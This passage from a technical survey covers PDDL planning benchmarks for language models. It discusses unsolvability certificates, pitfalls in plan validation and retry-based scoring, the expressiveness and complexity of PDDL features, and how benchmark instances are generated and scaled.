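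Eriksson and colleagues show that for several standard kinds of formula, a program can check all three properties in time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the task, though the certificate may be enormous. They tested the method by adding it to the planner Fast Downward. In one configuration, the planner found 212 tasks unsolvable and wrote certificates for 136 of them within its limits of 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory. A separate program confirmed 123 of those certificates. In another configuration, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. Programs that check certificates can have bugs too, so Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, wrote a checker and proved it correct in the proof assistant Lean.

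Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, extended this approach to timed actions. They first posted the work in October 2025 and later revised it to include numbers. In one of their examples, someone in a dark cellar has to mend three fuses by the light of a single match. The match burns for five seconds, each fuse takes two seconds, and only one hand is free, so the job cannot be done. Their system proves such claims in four steps:

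1. An ordinary program fills in the variables of the PDDL task.
2. A translator turns the result into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines that move between a few states and have clocks. One automaton represents each action, and another watches for the goal.
3. An ordinary model checker, a program that explores everything such a network can do, searches for a way to reach the goal. If it finds none, it writes a certificate.
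4. A certificate checker tests the certificate.

The researchers proved the translator correct in Isabelle, and the certificate checker already had such a proof. The central theorem is that if a valid plan exists, the network can reach the goal. So if the network cannot reach the goal, no valid plan exists. The network may also reach the goal in ways that match no valid plan, because it tests numeric conditions only at the start and end of an action. This can prevent the system from proving that a task is unsolvable, but it cannot lead to a false proof.

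The system proved 75 of 397 test instances unsolvable, while the best unverified program proved 146. Most of the system's failures came from running out of time or memory. Its users still have to trust the unproved program in the first step, the PDDL parser, and Isabelle itself. AI models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that cover numbers, but users don't have to trust those models because Isabelle checks every step of the proof. A person still has to read the definitions and check that they are correct.

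One of those definitions forbids two copies of the same action, applied to the same objects, from overlapping in time. Wang and Abdulaziz added this rule because, without it, no algorithm can determine for every timed planning task whether a plan exists when interfering events may be arbitrarily close together. A task judged "unsolvable" may therefore still have a plan that breaks the rule.

Certificates can also prove that a plan is optimal. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) proves in Isabelle that one such format is sound. Each certificate shows that every plan for a task costs at least some amount B, so a valid plan that costs exactly B must be optimal. Benchmark designers could in principle use these certificates to justify their optimal plan lengths without trusting the planner that computed them.

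### Errors outside the validator

A perfect validator can still give a misleading score, because it checks only the list of actions it receives. Language models often answer in ordinary sentences, which another program must convert into actions. Suppose a model answers the three-block task with "Move C to the table, then put B on C and A on B." The answer is reasonable, but it describes three moves and the plan needs six actions. The model fails if a strict converter finds no legal actions in the sentence, but passes if a more generous one splits each move into two actions. If the converter is itself a language model, it might add a missing move, and the score would then include some of the converter's planning.

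A checker can also reject a good plan because it is written incorrectly. A model that swaps the arguments and writes `(unstack a c)` for "take C off A" gets the same verdict as a model that can't solve the puzzle. Katz and colleagues warn against single scores that mix abilities such as formatting and planning, and recommend reporting results for each stage. For a PDDL test, this could mean counting unreadable answers separately from invalid plans.

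Some researchers write their own checking code for a task instead of using a validator. Katz and colleagues observe that such code may fail to test whether the actions are allowed at all, and they say this has happened in published work on language models. Blocksworld shows how bad the result can be. Suppose a checker applies the effects of each action but skips the preconditions, and a model gives this plan for the three blocks:

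1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

The third action is illegal because C is still on top of A. The faulty checker applies it anyway, and the plan ends with A on B, B on C, and C on A, a ring of three blocks resting on nothing. Both goal facts are true in this state, so the checker accepts the plan and records it as two actions shorter than the optimal one.

Other benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers. Katz and colleagues name two such benchmarks and call the practice unreliable for planning, although they give no error rates. Their case is still strong when the task exists in PDDL. To judge a plan of 1,000 actions, a language model has to track the state throughout, which is much of what the test is supposed to measure. A validator does this with a few thousand simple operations and gives the same answer each time.

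The argument is weaker for open-ended tasks, such as planning a pleasant holiday, which have no exact definition of success. Katz and colleagues reply that researchers should first find a well-defined version of such a task, so that a program can check the answers. That makes the score trustworthy, but this version may leave out much of what made the original task interesting.

### Retrying until a plan passes

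A validator can also be part of the system under test. The model proposes a plan, the validator checks it, and the model tries again until a plan passes. Katz and colleagues accept that this makes the system sound, meaning that it never returns an invalid plan if the validator is correct. Checking plans this way does not make the model better at finding them.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

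1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The random solver in the previous section, which finds the six-action plan about once in 216 attempts, has about a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000. So a high score may reflect the number of attempts more than any ability to plan.

Blind retrying stops working on longer tasks. If a plan required 20 choices, each with three options and only one right answer, a random solver would need about 3.5 billion attempts on average. Katz and colleagues argue that retrying works only when valid plans are common among the candidates, or when the model tends to produce plans close to valid ones, often because it has seen similar solutions. They therefore ask researchers to report how many attempts the model had and how often its plans passed, and to use new instances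 to distinguish planning from memory.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is no longer true if the model receives the validator's messages. If VAL's output includes which precondition failed and how to satisfy it, the feedback supplies some of the reasoning. A study can separate VAL's contribution from the model's by comparing a model that receives this advice with one that receives only the result that its plan was invalid.

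## What can be expressed in PDDL and what each feature costs

The Blocksworld file uses only STRIPS, in which an action always has the same effects. PDDL also has types, quantifiers, conditional effects, derived predicates, numbers and durations. Some of these features only save the author typing. Others make plans much shorter, and numbers can make it impossible to determine whether a task has a solution.

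### Two meanings of "expressive"

Calling one planning language more expressive than another can mean that it can describe tasks the other cannot. For example, a task with a truck whose fuel level can take any value has infinitely many possible states, while a STRIPS task always has finitely many. "More expressive" can also mean that the language describes the same tasks more briefly.

Nebel defined brevity precisely using compilation schemes, which translate one planning formalism into another. The translated task must have a plan exactly when the original has one, and its description may be only polynomially longer. The scheme must translate the actions independently of the initial state and the goal. Otherwise, it could solve the task and output a trivial one with the same answer, and every formalism would count as equally expressive. Nebel sets no limit on translation time, so if no scheme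 exists between two formalisms, more computing time can't produce one.

Schemes also differ in how much they lengthen plans. Some add at most a fixed number of actions. Others multiply a plan's length by at most a constant ("linear growth"), or by an amount that depends polynomially on the size of the task ("polynomial growth"). Nebel uses this to judge how hard a feature is to add to an existing planner. The developer can simply translate the feature away if plans grow at most linearly, but the planner probably needs a significant extension if they must grow more than that.

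### Types, negation and quantifiers

Types sort objects into kinds:

```
(:types thing place - object
        truck package - thing)
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (at ?t ?from)
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

A STRIPS author can get the same plans by listing facts such as `(truck t1)` in the initial state and adding `(truck ?t)`, `(place ?from)` and `(place ?to)` to the precondition, but types make it easier to fill in the variables. With 5 trucks, 20 packages and 10 places, a program that uses the types has 500 ways to fill in `drive`, while one that tries all 35 objects in every position has 42,875.

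Negative preconditions can also be translated into STRIPS with little overhead. If an action requires `(not (locked ?door))`, a STRIPS author can replace that condition with an opposite fact, `(unlocked ?door)`, and make every action that changes one fact also change the other. This at most doubles the number of facts, and Nebel proves that plans do not get longer.

The quantifiers `forall` and `exists` refer to all objects at once:

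```
:precondition (forall (?b - block) (ontable ?b))
```

With three blocks, this is short for `(and (ontable a) (ontable b) (ontable c))`. `exists` is also shorthand, for a long `or`. An `or` is harder to remove. Suppose opening a vault requires the red key or the blue key, and also a torch or a lamp. In STRIPS this takes four actions, one for each combination. With ten such pairs it takes 1,024 actions.

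Nebel shows that no translation can avoid this kind of growth if plans may grow only linearly. If longer plans are acceptable, extra actions can evaluate a precondition piece by piece and record each result as a fact. Each original action then becomes at most *m* + 1 actions, where *m* is the largest number of sub-formulas in any precondition.

### Conditional effects and the briefcase

A conditional effect happens only if some condition holds when the action takes place. The 1998 PDDL manual illustrates this with a briefcase that carries its contents along when it moves. In a simplified version:

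```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (case-at ?from)
  :effect (and (not (case-at ?from)) (case-at ?to)
               (forall (?x - item)
                 (when (in ?x)
                   (and (not (at ?x ?from)) (at ?x ?to))))))
```

The `forall` gives one conditional effect per item. If the keys are in the briefcase and the book is not, `(move home office)` takes the keys to the office and leaves the book at home.

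A STRIPS action cannot do this, because its effects are the same every time. The obvious translation has a separate action for each possible set of contents. This one covers the keys without the book:

```
(:action move-with-keys-only
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (case-at ?from) (in keys) (out book))
  :effect (and (not (case-at ?from)) (case-at ?to)
               (not (at keys ?from)) (at keys ?to)))
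```

Two items need four such actions, and *n* items need 2ⁿ.

Nebel proves that no translation avoids exponential growth if plans may grow only linearly. The proof works by counting. Suppose a translator handles 20 items with 100 ordinary actions and uses at most three actions per trip. There are 1,010,101 plans of up to three actions but 1,048,576 possible contents of the briefcase, so two different contents must share a plan. Say they differ in whether the book is in the briefcase. The actions have fixed effects, so the shared plan either takes the book to the office both times or leaves it at home both times, which is wrong for one of the two contents. Adding actions only delays the problem until there are more items. If the number of actions grows polynomially with the number of items and the limit on steps stays fixed, the number of plans also grows polynomially, while the number of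 possible contents doubles with each item.

The alternative is to let plans get longer and handle the items one by one. Here the items stand in a fixed order, and the fact `(turn ?x)` marks the one that comes next:

```
(:action start-move
  :parameters (?from ?to ?x)
  :precondition (and (ready) (case-at ?from) (first ?x))
  :effect (and (not (ready)) (trip ?from ?to) (turn ?x)
               (not (case-at ?from)) (case-at ?to)))

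(:action carry
  :parameters (?x ?next ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (trip ?from ?to) (turn ?x)
                     (next ?x ?next) (in ?x))
  :effect (and (not (at ?x ?from)) (at ?x ?to)
               (not (turn ?x)) (turn ?next)))

(:action leave
  :parameters (?x ?next)
  :precondition (and (turn ?x) (next ?x ?next) (out ?x))
  :effect (and (not (turn ?x)) (turn ?next)))

(:action end-move
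  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (trip ?from ?to) (turn end))
  :effect (and (not (trip ?from ?to)) (not (turn end)) (ready)))
```

The initial state includes `(ready)`, `(first keys)`, `(next keys book)` and `(next book end)`, where `end` is a marker, not an item. Every other action has `(ready)` as a precondition, so nothing else can happen during a trip. The goal also includes `(ready)`, because otherwise a plan could stop halfway, with the briefcase at the office and the book inside it still recorded as at home.

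The table compares the two translations for one trip. The original domain needs a single `move` action whatever the number of items.

| Items | One action per contents: actions available | Bookkeeping: actions available | Bookkeeping: steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22 | 12 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 42 | 22 |

Nebel's general scheme records all the effects before applying any, because one conditional effect may change a fact that another depends on. Each original action becomes at most 3 + 2*m* actions, where *m* is the largest number of conditional effects in any action. Nebel thought such growth was of little practical interest in 2000, when planners could handle far fewer than 100 steps.

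A domain author can sometimes avoid the problem by describing the world differently. For example, an item in the briefcase could have no location of its own until someone takes it out, so that moving the briefcase changes only the briefcase's location. But this changes the task slightly, because a book inside a briefcase at the office no longer counts as being at the office.

The universal domain by Haslum and Corrêa shows how much the choice of features affects plan length. Any propositional planning task, meaning one with no variables left to fill in, can be written as an instance of this domain. Their short version has a single action template, `apply`, which uses `forall` and conditional effects. Their STRIPS version has ten templates, which check preconditions and make changes one fact at a time. The six-action plan for the three blocks still takes six actions in the short version but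 takes 47 in the STRIPS version. The puzzle is the same in both, so plan length is a poor measure of how much reasoning a task requires, at least across domains.

### Derived predicates

No action changes a derived predicate directly. Its truth follows from other facts by a rule. Edelkamp and Hoffmann, in *PDDL2.2*, the language definition for the fourth planning competition in 2004, use `above` in Blocksworld as their example:

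```
(:derived (above ?top ?low)
  (or (on ?top ?low)
      (exists (?mid) (and (above ?mid ?low) (on ?top ?mid)))))
```

Block x is above block y if x is directly on y, or on some block that is above y. After every action, the planner discards the old derived facts and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. When A is on B and B is on C, the rule first gives `(above a b)` and `(above b c)`, and then `(above a c)`. A rule may not depend on a derived fact being false, so the rules give the same result in any order.

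With conditional effects, ordinary Blocksworld actions can keep track of `above` fairly easily, because only the top block of a pile can move. Lifting a block ends its `above` relations, and stacking it puts it above its new base and everything under that base. Edelkamp and Hoffmann call it "very awkward" to express `above` through the effects of ordinary actions, but that description better fits the cases they had in mind for the competition, such as electricity networks. If someone opens a switch, a house loses power only if no other route connects it to the supply, which is much harder to work out with ordinary effects.

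Derived predicates can also be harder to remove than conditional effects. According to Edelkamp and Hoffmann, Nebel proved that removing them makes either the task description or the plan exponentially longer in the worst case. A validator avoids this problem, though, because it can easily compute the derived facts from the ordinary ones.

The 1998 version of PDDL already had derived predicates, called "axioms", but no competition used them before 2004. According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only a subset of the language, which is why a domain file lists the features it requires. In 2004 the competition organisers planned to supply translated versions of the new domains, with artificial actions and facts, for planners that could not read the originals.

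### Numbers

Numbers came into the language with PDDL2.1, which puts STRIPS and the logical features above at level 1, numbers at level 2 and durations at level 3. With numbers, the `drive` action can use fuel:

```
(:functions (fuel ?t - truck)
            (distance ?from ?to - place))

(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from)
                     (>= (fuel ?t) (distance ?from ?to)))
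  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)
               (decrease (fuel ?t) (distance ?from ?to))))
```

If a truck's fuel is always a whole number from 0 to 100, an author can replace that number with 101 ordinary facts per truck, one for each level. Without such limits, a task can have infinitely many states, in which case no STRIPS task can represent it.

Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that numeric planning is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always determine whether a numeric task has a plan. The numbers in a task can serve as a computer's memory and the actions as its program. For instance, an action might move the program from line 3 to line 7 if the counter is zero. If the goal is for the program to stop, the task has a plan exactly when the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore determine whether any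 program stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

Even a restricted form of numeric planning becomes undecidable with very few numeric variables, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Helmert's work showed that this form is decidable with one numeric variable and undecidable with three. Later research found that two numeric variables and one true-or-false fact are enough to make it undecidable. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, proved that it is decidable with exactly two numeric variables and nothing else.

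Undecidability has little effect on scoring plans, because a validator only has to do the arithmetic for each step. If a plan exists, a program that tries all plans in order of length will eventually find one. Undecidability is a problem when a test includes numeric tasks with no solution, because a planner may run forever without establishing that there is no plan.

### Durations

PDDL calls an action that takes time a durative action. In this example, two acrobats pose by leaning against each other:

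```
(:durative-action lean
  :parameters (?p ?partner - acrobat)
  :duration (= ?duration 5)
  :condition (and (at start (partners ?p ?partner))
                  (over all (leaning ?partner)))
  :effect (and (at start (leaning ?p))
               (at end (not (leaning ?p)))
               (at end (posed ?p))))
```

Ann and Ben can each lean only while the other is leaning. The `partners` condition prevents Ann from leaning on herself. *PDDL2.1* treats a timed plan as a sequence of instantaneous starts and ends.

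PDDL2.2 also added events that happen at known times whatever the planner does. The line `(at 9 (shop-open))` in the initial state opens a shop at time 9, and `(at 20 (not (shop-open)))` closes it at time 20.

Researchers can also translate durations into other parts of PDDL. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (Micheli, Scala and Valentini, 2026) translates timed tasks into PDDL+, an extension in which processes and events can change the world without the planner choosing them. The translation is polynomial and assumes that no action overlaps with another copy of itself. Researchers had known since PDDL+ was introduced that this was possible, but nobody had published a practical method.

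Many planners would probably fail on the acrobats' task, although it looks easy. Ann and Ben must start at exactly the same moment, because if one starts first, the other is not yet leaning and the first one's condition fails immediately. The semantics allows a simultaneous start because the `over all` conditions apply only between an action's start and end.

Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2026), in *Over All, PDDL Semantics is Simultaneously Simple and Hard to Get Right*, tested seven timed planners on three small patterns that require two events to coincide. One pattern has the same structure as the acrobats' task. Every planner failed on at least one pattern, either by wrongly reporting that the task had no solution or by never finishing. The researchers attribute this to the way such planners usually search, adding one start or end at a time and checking the conditions after each, so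 that the planners never reach a state in which both acrobats are leaning.

Trying every group of simultaneous events would fix this but would make the search far too large. Gigante and colleagues therefore worked out which groups can matter and had their planner try only those. The planner then solved such tasks and ran about as fast as before on most benchmarks, but it was slower on two of the four competition domains.

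None of the competition benchmarks requires events to coincide, so the flaw has probably not affected past results. Some researchers also consider it a defect that PDDL2.1 allows plans that depend on exact simultaneity, which nobody can achieve in the physical world. Still, a test designer should not label a timed task "unsolvable" because a planner found no plan, since a language model that answered the acrobats' task correctly would then be marked wrong. A separately checked certificate of the kind described in the previous section is a safer basis for the label.

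### How hard planning is in general

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) and *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) established how hard it is to decide whether a task has a plan. The table gives their main results and the result for numbers. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input.

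| Kind of task | Deciding whether a plan exists | Source |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS without variables | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
| The same, with conditional effects | PSPACE-complete | Nebel |
| STRIPS with variables | EXPSPACE-complete | Erol and colleagues |
| STRIPS with variables, one fixed domain | In PSPACE, and PSPACE-complete for some domains | Erol and colleagues |
| Numeric quantities | Undecidable in general | Helmert, 2002 |

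Adding conditional effects does not change the complexity class of planning, even though rewriting a domain without them can require exponentially many actions. The complexity class therefore does not measure how concisely a language can describe a problem.

Bylander's argument that PSPACE is enough starts from the fact that a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with *n* facts it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. To check whether a plan leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible state as the halfway point, then check each half in the same way. At any time it has to remember only about one state per halving, or about *n* states in total. The three-block task has 16 facts, so it takes 16 halvings. The method uses little memory, but it would take far too long on large tasks.

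STRIPS planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, because STRIPS actions can simulate any computer whose memory is limited to a polynomial in the size of its input. Bylander proves that this holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. More than 30 years later, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) were still studying the case with one precondition and one effect in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

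Much of the difficulty of planning comes from deleting facts. If actions only add facts, a plan never needs the same action twice, so any solvable problem has a short plan. If the preconditions also contain no negation, a planner can keep applying every available action until nothing changes, then check whether the goal holds.

Variables make planning harder because they let a short description refer to a huge number of facts. A predicate with *k* arguments and *m* objects gives *m*ᵏ possible facts. With two objects and 20 arguments, that is more than a million, and a single state can contain that many. Most benchmarks fix the domain, and therefore *k*, and vary the instance, so the number of facts grows only polynomially with the number of objects.

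### How hard a single domain is

Planning can remain hard even when the domain is fixed. Haslum and Corrêa note that a fixed STRIPS domain with one action template and one changing predicate can already be PSPACE-hard. But a particular domain may be much easier than the language as a whole, and in Blocksworld the difficulty depends on what the test requires.

Finding any valid plan in Blocksworld takes polynomial time, because a planner can unstack all the blocks and rebuild. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method always solves in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from blocks that are in each other's way. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is A on D and C on B. A cannot move to D until C leaves, and C cannot move to B until A leaves, so one of them must wait on the table. In a larger instance, one block may be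 part of several such cycles, and moving it to the table breaks all of them. The hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks to set aside that breaks every cycle.

Without making these choices, a solver can still find a plan at most twice as long as the shortest. It can leave alone the blocks that are already in their final position and move every other block at most twice, once to the table and once into place. Any plan has to move each of those other blocks at least once. In the competition's scoring for satisficing planners, this method would earn at least half a point on every Blocksworld task if the reference plan is optimal. A test that requires shortest plans is therefore much harder than one that accepts any plan, even on the same instances.

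In other domains, the difficulty is the length of the answer. Erol and colleagues mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so its length is easy to calculate, but writing it out takes exponential time. For 20 discs, the solution has 1,048,575 moves. A language model might know the simple rule that generates them and still fail because it could not write that much.

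PDDL can also express problems that involve little planning. Katz and colleagues give the examples of Sudoku and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A PDDL version of Sudoku can define an action that puts a digit in an empty cell if the digit is not yet in that cell's row, column or box. A valid plan has one action per empty cell, and the actions can be in any order, so the difficulty lies in choosing the digits.

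A planner is the wrong baseline for a language model on such a task, even if the model beats it. Katz and colleagues say that SAT or constraint solvers are better baselines, and they advise researchers to check first whether the order of decisions matters.

Most PDDL tests of language models use STRIPS with types. This keeps the files short and lets researchers use almost any planner or validator, but they learn little from the scores about how models handle numbers, overlapping actions or conditional effects. Translating a richer domain into STRIPS doesn't solve this problem. In the original briefcase domain, a model has to work out that moving the briefcase also moves the keys inside it. In the STRIPS version with bookkeeping actions, the model instead has to write a separate `carry` or `leave` step for every item, and the preconditions determine which.

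## Generating new tasks and controlling their difficulty

A benchmark needs many instances of each domain, and researchers rarely write them by hand. They use a generator, a program that takes size parameters and a random seed (a number that fixes its random choices) and writes a problem file. The same parameters and seed always give the same file, so a research group can publish a test set as a short list of numbers, or make a new one by changing the seeds.

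### A Blocksworld generator, step by step

The Blocksworld generator in the collection by Seipp and colleagues asks for the number of blocks. With five blocks, it might work like this:

1. It draws a random arrangement as the initial state. Suppose b2, b5 and b1 form one pile, from bottom to top, and b4 and b3 form another.
2. It draws a second arrangement as the goal. Suppose b1 is now on b3, and b5, b4 and b2 form the other pile.
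3. It writes a problem file. The goal keeps only the `on` facts.

```
(define (problem five-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
  (:init (ontable b2) (on b5 b2) (on b1 b5) (clear b1)
         (ontable b4) (on b3 b4) (clear b3)
         (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on b1 b3) (on b4 b5) (on b2 b4))))
```

The generator draws the arrangements with BWSTATES, a program that Slaney and Thiébaux offer in *Blocks World* for scientific experiments. BWSTATES makes every arrangement equally likely, so each of the 13 arrangements of three blocks comes up one time in 13. A simpler program might take the blocks in random order and put each one on the table or on an existing pile, with every option equally likely. With three blocks, it would leave all of them on the table one time in 6 but build any particular tower only one time in 24.

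Because the goal keeps only `on` facts, it is empty when the goal arrangement has every block on the table, and the empty plan is then valid. Of the 169 ways to pair an initial and a goal arrangement of three blocks, 37 are solved at the start. With ten blocks, the proportion is about three in a million. Designers of small tests should therefore discard instances that need no actions.

The last step is to confirm that a plan exists. Blocksworld tasks don't need this check, because unstacking all the blocks and then building the goal stacks always works. In other domains, a randomly generated task may have no solution. The FreeCell generator, for example, deals cards at random, and some deals are impossible to win.

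Some generators guarantee that every instance is solvable. *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, 2021) describes the generator for Nomystery, a domain in which a truck delivers packages on limited fuel. The generator computes the minimum fuel needed, then gives the truck that amount multiplied by a number C of at least 1. If a generator has no such guarantee, the designer has to run a planner on every instance to check that it is solvable.

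The public collection of generators has 60 entries, some with several versions of a domain, and Katz and colleagues say it covers more than 60 domains. The parameters depend on the domain. For a bartending task, the user chooses the numbers of cocktails, ingredients and shot glasses. Some generators are less convenient. For example, changing the number of floors in the Elevators domain requires editing the program's source code.

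### Why a larger instance is not always harder

With the hand empty, *n* blocks have

∑ₖ C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) · *n*! / *k*!

arrangements, where *k* is the number of piles and runs from 1 to *n*. To see why, lay the blocks in a row, which can happen in *n*! ways. Cutting the row into *k* piles means choosing *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 gaps. The order of the piles on the table doesn't matter, so each arrangement comes up *k*! times. Three blocks give 6 arrangements with one pile, 6 with two piles and 1 with three, or 13 in total. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these totals under *Number of "sets of lists"*.

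The table compares the totals in Helmert (2026, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*) with the length of the plan made by unstacking everything and rebuilding.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Most actions that unstacking and rebuilding can take |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 501 | 16 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 36 |
| 18 | 588,633,468,315,403,843 | 68 |

The last column is 4(*n* − 1), the most actions the recipe can need. At least one block starts on the table, so at most *n* − 1 blocks have to come down. At least one block is at the bottom of a pile in the goal, so at most *n* − 1 blocks have to go back up. Each of these moves takes two actions, so 477 blocks need at most 1,904 actions. Following the recipe never requires comparing alternatives, so the number of arrangements doesn't affect how much work it takes.

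In the five-block instance above, the recipe takes 12 actions. The shortest plan takes 10, because it puts b3 on the table first, then moves b1 straight onto b3. Finding such shortcuts is the hard part of Blocksworld. Slaney and Thiébaux wrote a program specifically for this, BWOPT, which handles up to about 150 blocks.

Difficulty can also change while size stays the same. Two Nomystery instances may have identical maps and packages, but if one truck has twice the fuel it needs and the other has only just enough, the second has to follow a nearly perfect route. In other domains, a small increase in size has a large effect. In Cavediving, divers lay air tanks at one depth so that other divers can go deeper, and plan length grows exponentially with cave depth.

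### Autoscale

Competition organisers used to choose generator parameters by hand, and the resulting instances became less useful over time. Torralba and colleagues found that the competition's collection had between 5 and 150 instances per domain. Modern planners solved every instance in some domains, while in others the instances were far too hard for planners that must find shortest plans.

Scaling new instances of a domain can change which planner looks best. Torralba and colleagues compared three planners on four domains. On the old instances, Dual-BFWS solved 80, OLCFF 77 and LAMA 70. On newly scaled instances of the same domains, OLCFF solved 85, LAMA 68 and Dual-BFWS 66.

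The new instances came from Autoscale, a tool that chooses parameters automatically:

1. The designer supplies a generator, a sensible range for each parameter, a group of strong planners and a weaker baseline planner.
2. Autoscale tries sequences of sizes that rise in a straight line. For Nomystery it chose 5 locations and 9 packages, then 6 and 10, 7 and 11, 8 and 13, and so on.
3. It generates three instances of each size and times the planners on them, with a limit of three minutes. It prefers sequences in which the best planner's time grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 at each step.
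4. It selects 30 parameter settings for the domain. Ideally the baseline solves 2 to 6 of them within 30 seconds, the strong planners solve 8 to 15 within three minutes, and the last would take an estimated 5 to 50 hours. The usual time limit is half an hour.
5. It generates the final instances with a new random seed, so that the test set does not consist of instances that happened to suit the planners in step 3.

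The steady growth in step 3 makes differences between planners visible, whereas large jumps in difficulty can hide them. Suppose the time limit is 300 seconds and each instance takes three times as long as the one before. A planner that solves one instance in 250 seconds would need 750 for the next. A planner twice as fast would need 375, so it would fail too, and both would get the same coverage.

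Torralba and colleagues tuned Autoscale with planners from 2014 or earlier and then tested it on planners from 2018. In Blocksworld, all eight later planners had solved all 35 old instances, but each solved only between 6 and 21 of the 30 new ones. The method failed in Miconic, a domain about a lift, where every planner solved every new instance. Some domains are so easy for planners that no instance of reasonable size is hard.

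Running time measures difficulty for planners, but different instances may be hard for a language model. Finding a long Miconic plan takes almost no search, but the model still has to write every action correctly and keep track of who is in the lift. Researchers testing language models may therefore need to scale plan length as well.

### Instances that differ only in names

If one instance has the goal of A on B and B on C, and another has the goal of X on Y and Y on Z from the matching initial state, renaming the objects turns any plan for one into a plan for the other. Katz and colleagues warn that generators do not prevent such copies, so a random split can put one copy in the training data and the other in the test set.

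Randomly generated Blocksworld instances with few blocks are likely to include copies, meaning instances that differ only in the names of the blocks. Three blocks allow 169 pairs of initial and goal arrangements, but only 29 are distinct once names are ignored. Five blocks allow 251,001 pairs, of which 2,111 are distinct. If a researcher drew 600 five-block instances at random, about 86 pairs of instances would be copies of each other. With ten blocks there are nearly a billion distinct instances, so accidental copies are rare. For five blocks, a program can find the copies by trying all 120 ways of renaming the blocks.

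Established benchmarks have had related problems. Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, in *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning*, found duplicate and unsolvable tasks in the competition's collection. According to the change log of their replacement, *Autoscale Benchmarks* (2021), a correction removed duplicates from two of its domains.

### Large instances with short plans

Researchers often split the data by size so that test instances don't duplicate training ones. A model might train on instances with 3 to 7 blocks and be tested on instances with up to 20. Katz and colleagues explain how this can go wrong if the researchers also limit plans to 10 actions, perhaps to keep planning manageable. Moving a block takes two actions, so a 10-action plan moves at most five blocks, and at least 15 blocks in a 20-block instance never move.

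Such a test still measures whether the model can pick out the relevant blocks from a longer description, but not whether it can make longer plans than it saw in training. To test that, researchers can split the training and test tasks by plan length or by the number of blocks that have to move.

### Unsolvable puzzles in a test

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a well-known study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size and reported "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain point. Some instances had no solution. The puzzles were not in PDDL, but generated PDDL tasks can also be unsolvable.

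In the river-crossing puzzle used by Shojaee and colleagues, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a boat that cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there are more.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across. The models had failed at every size above five, where no solution exists.

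The reason is fairly simple. When there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only whole pairs. Suppose six pairs start on the left:

- The boat can take at most three agents over, so the right bank then holds at most three pairs.
- Somebody must bring the boat back. If all the agents return, the group has made no progress. Otherwise a whole pair has to return, which leaves at most two pairs on the right.
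- At least four agents are now on the left. If only some of them cross, there are still agents on both banks, so the boat can take only one pair, and another pair has to bring it back.
- The only way out is for all four agents to cross together, and the boat holds three.

With five pairs, only three agents are left at that point, and they fit.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits from a separate analysis and finds that a four-person boat works at every size it tested, up to ten pairs.

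A checker alone cannot reveal this mistake, because it correctly rejects every plan. Searching the whole puzzle would have revealed it. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 situations. An ordinary computer can search them all in a moment.

The objection invalidates the evidence from river crossings with more than five pairs, but it doesn't affect the other three puzzles in the study (the Towers of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle and Blocksworld), which can be solved at every size.

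### Where planners limit the test

Exhaustive search is impossible for large instances, so designers depend on guarantees from the generator or on a planner. This choice limits what they can test. If the generator guarantees a solution, they can test whether a model produces valid plans at any size, including sizes that no planner can solve, because the validator needs only the model's plan. Autoscale can therefore include instances that would take a planner an estimated 50 hours.

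To label a plan as shortest or a task as unsolvable, the designer needs a planner that can establish this, so the test can contain only instances that the planner can handle. Tests that ask for a shortest plan therefore usually have much smaller instances than tests that ask for any valid plan. A model's failures on these smaller instances can be informative, but high scores do not show how it would do on instances too hard for planners.

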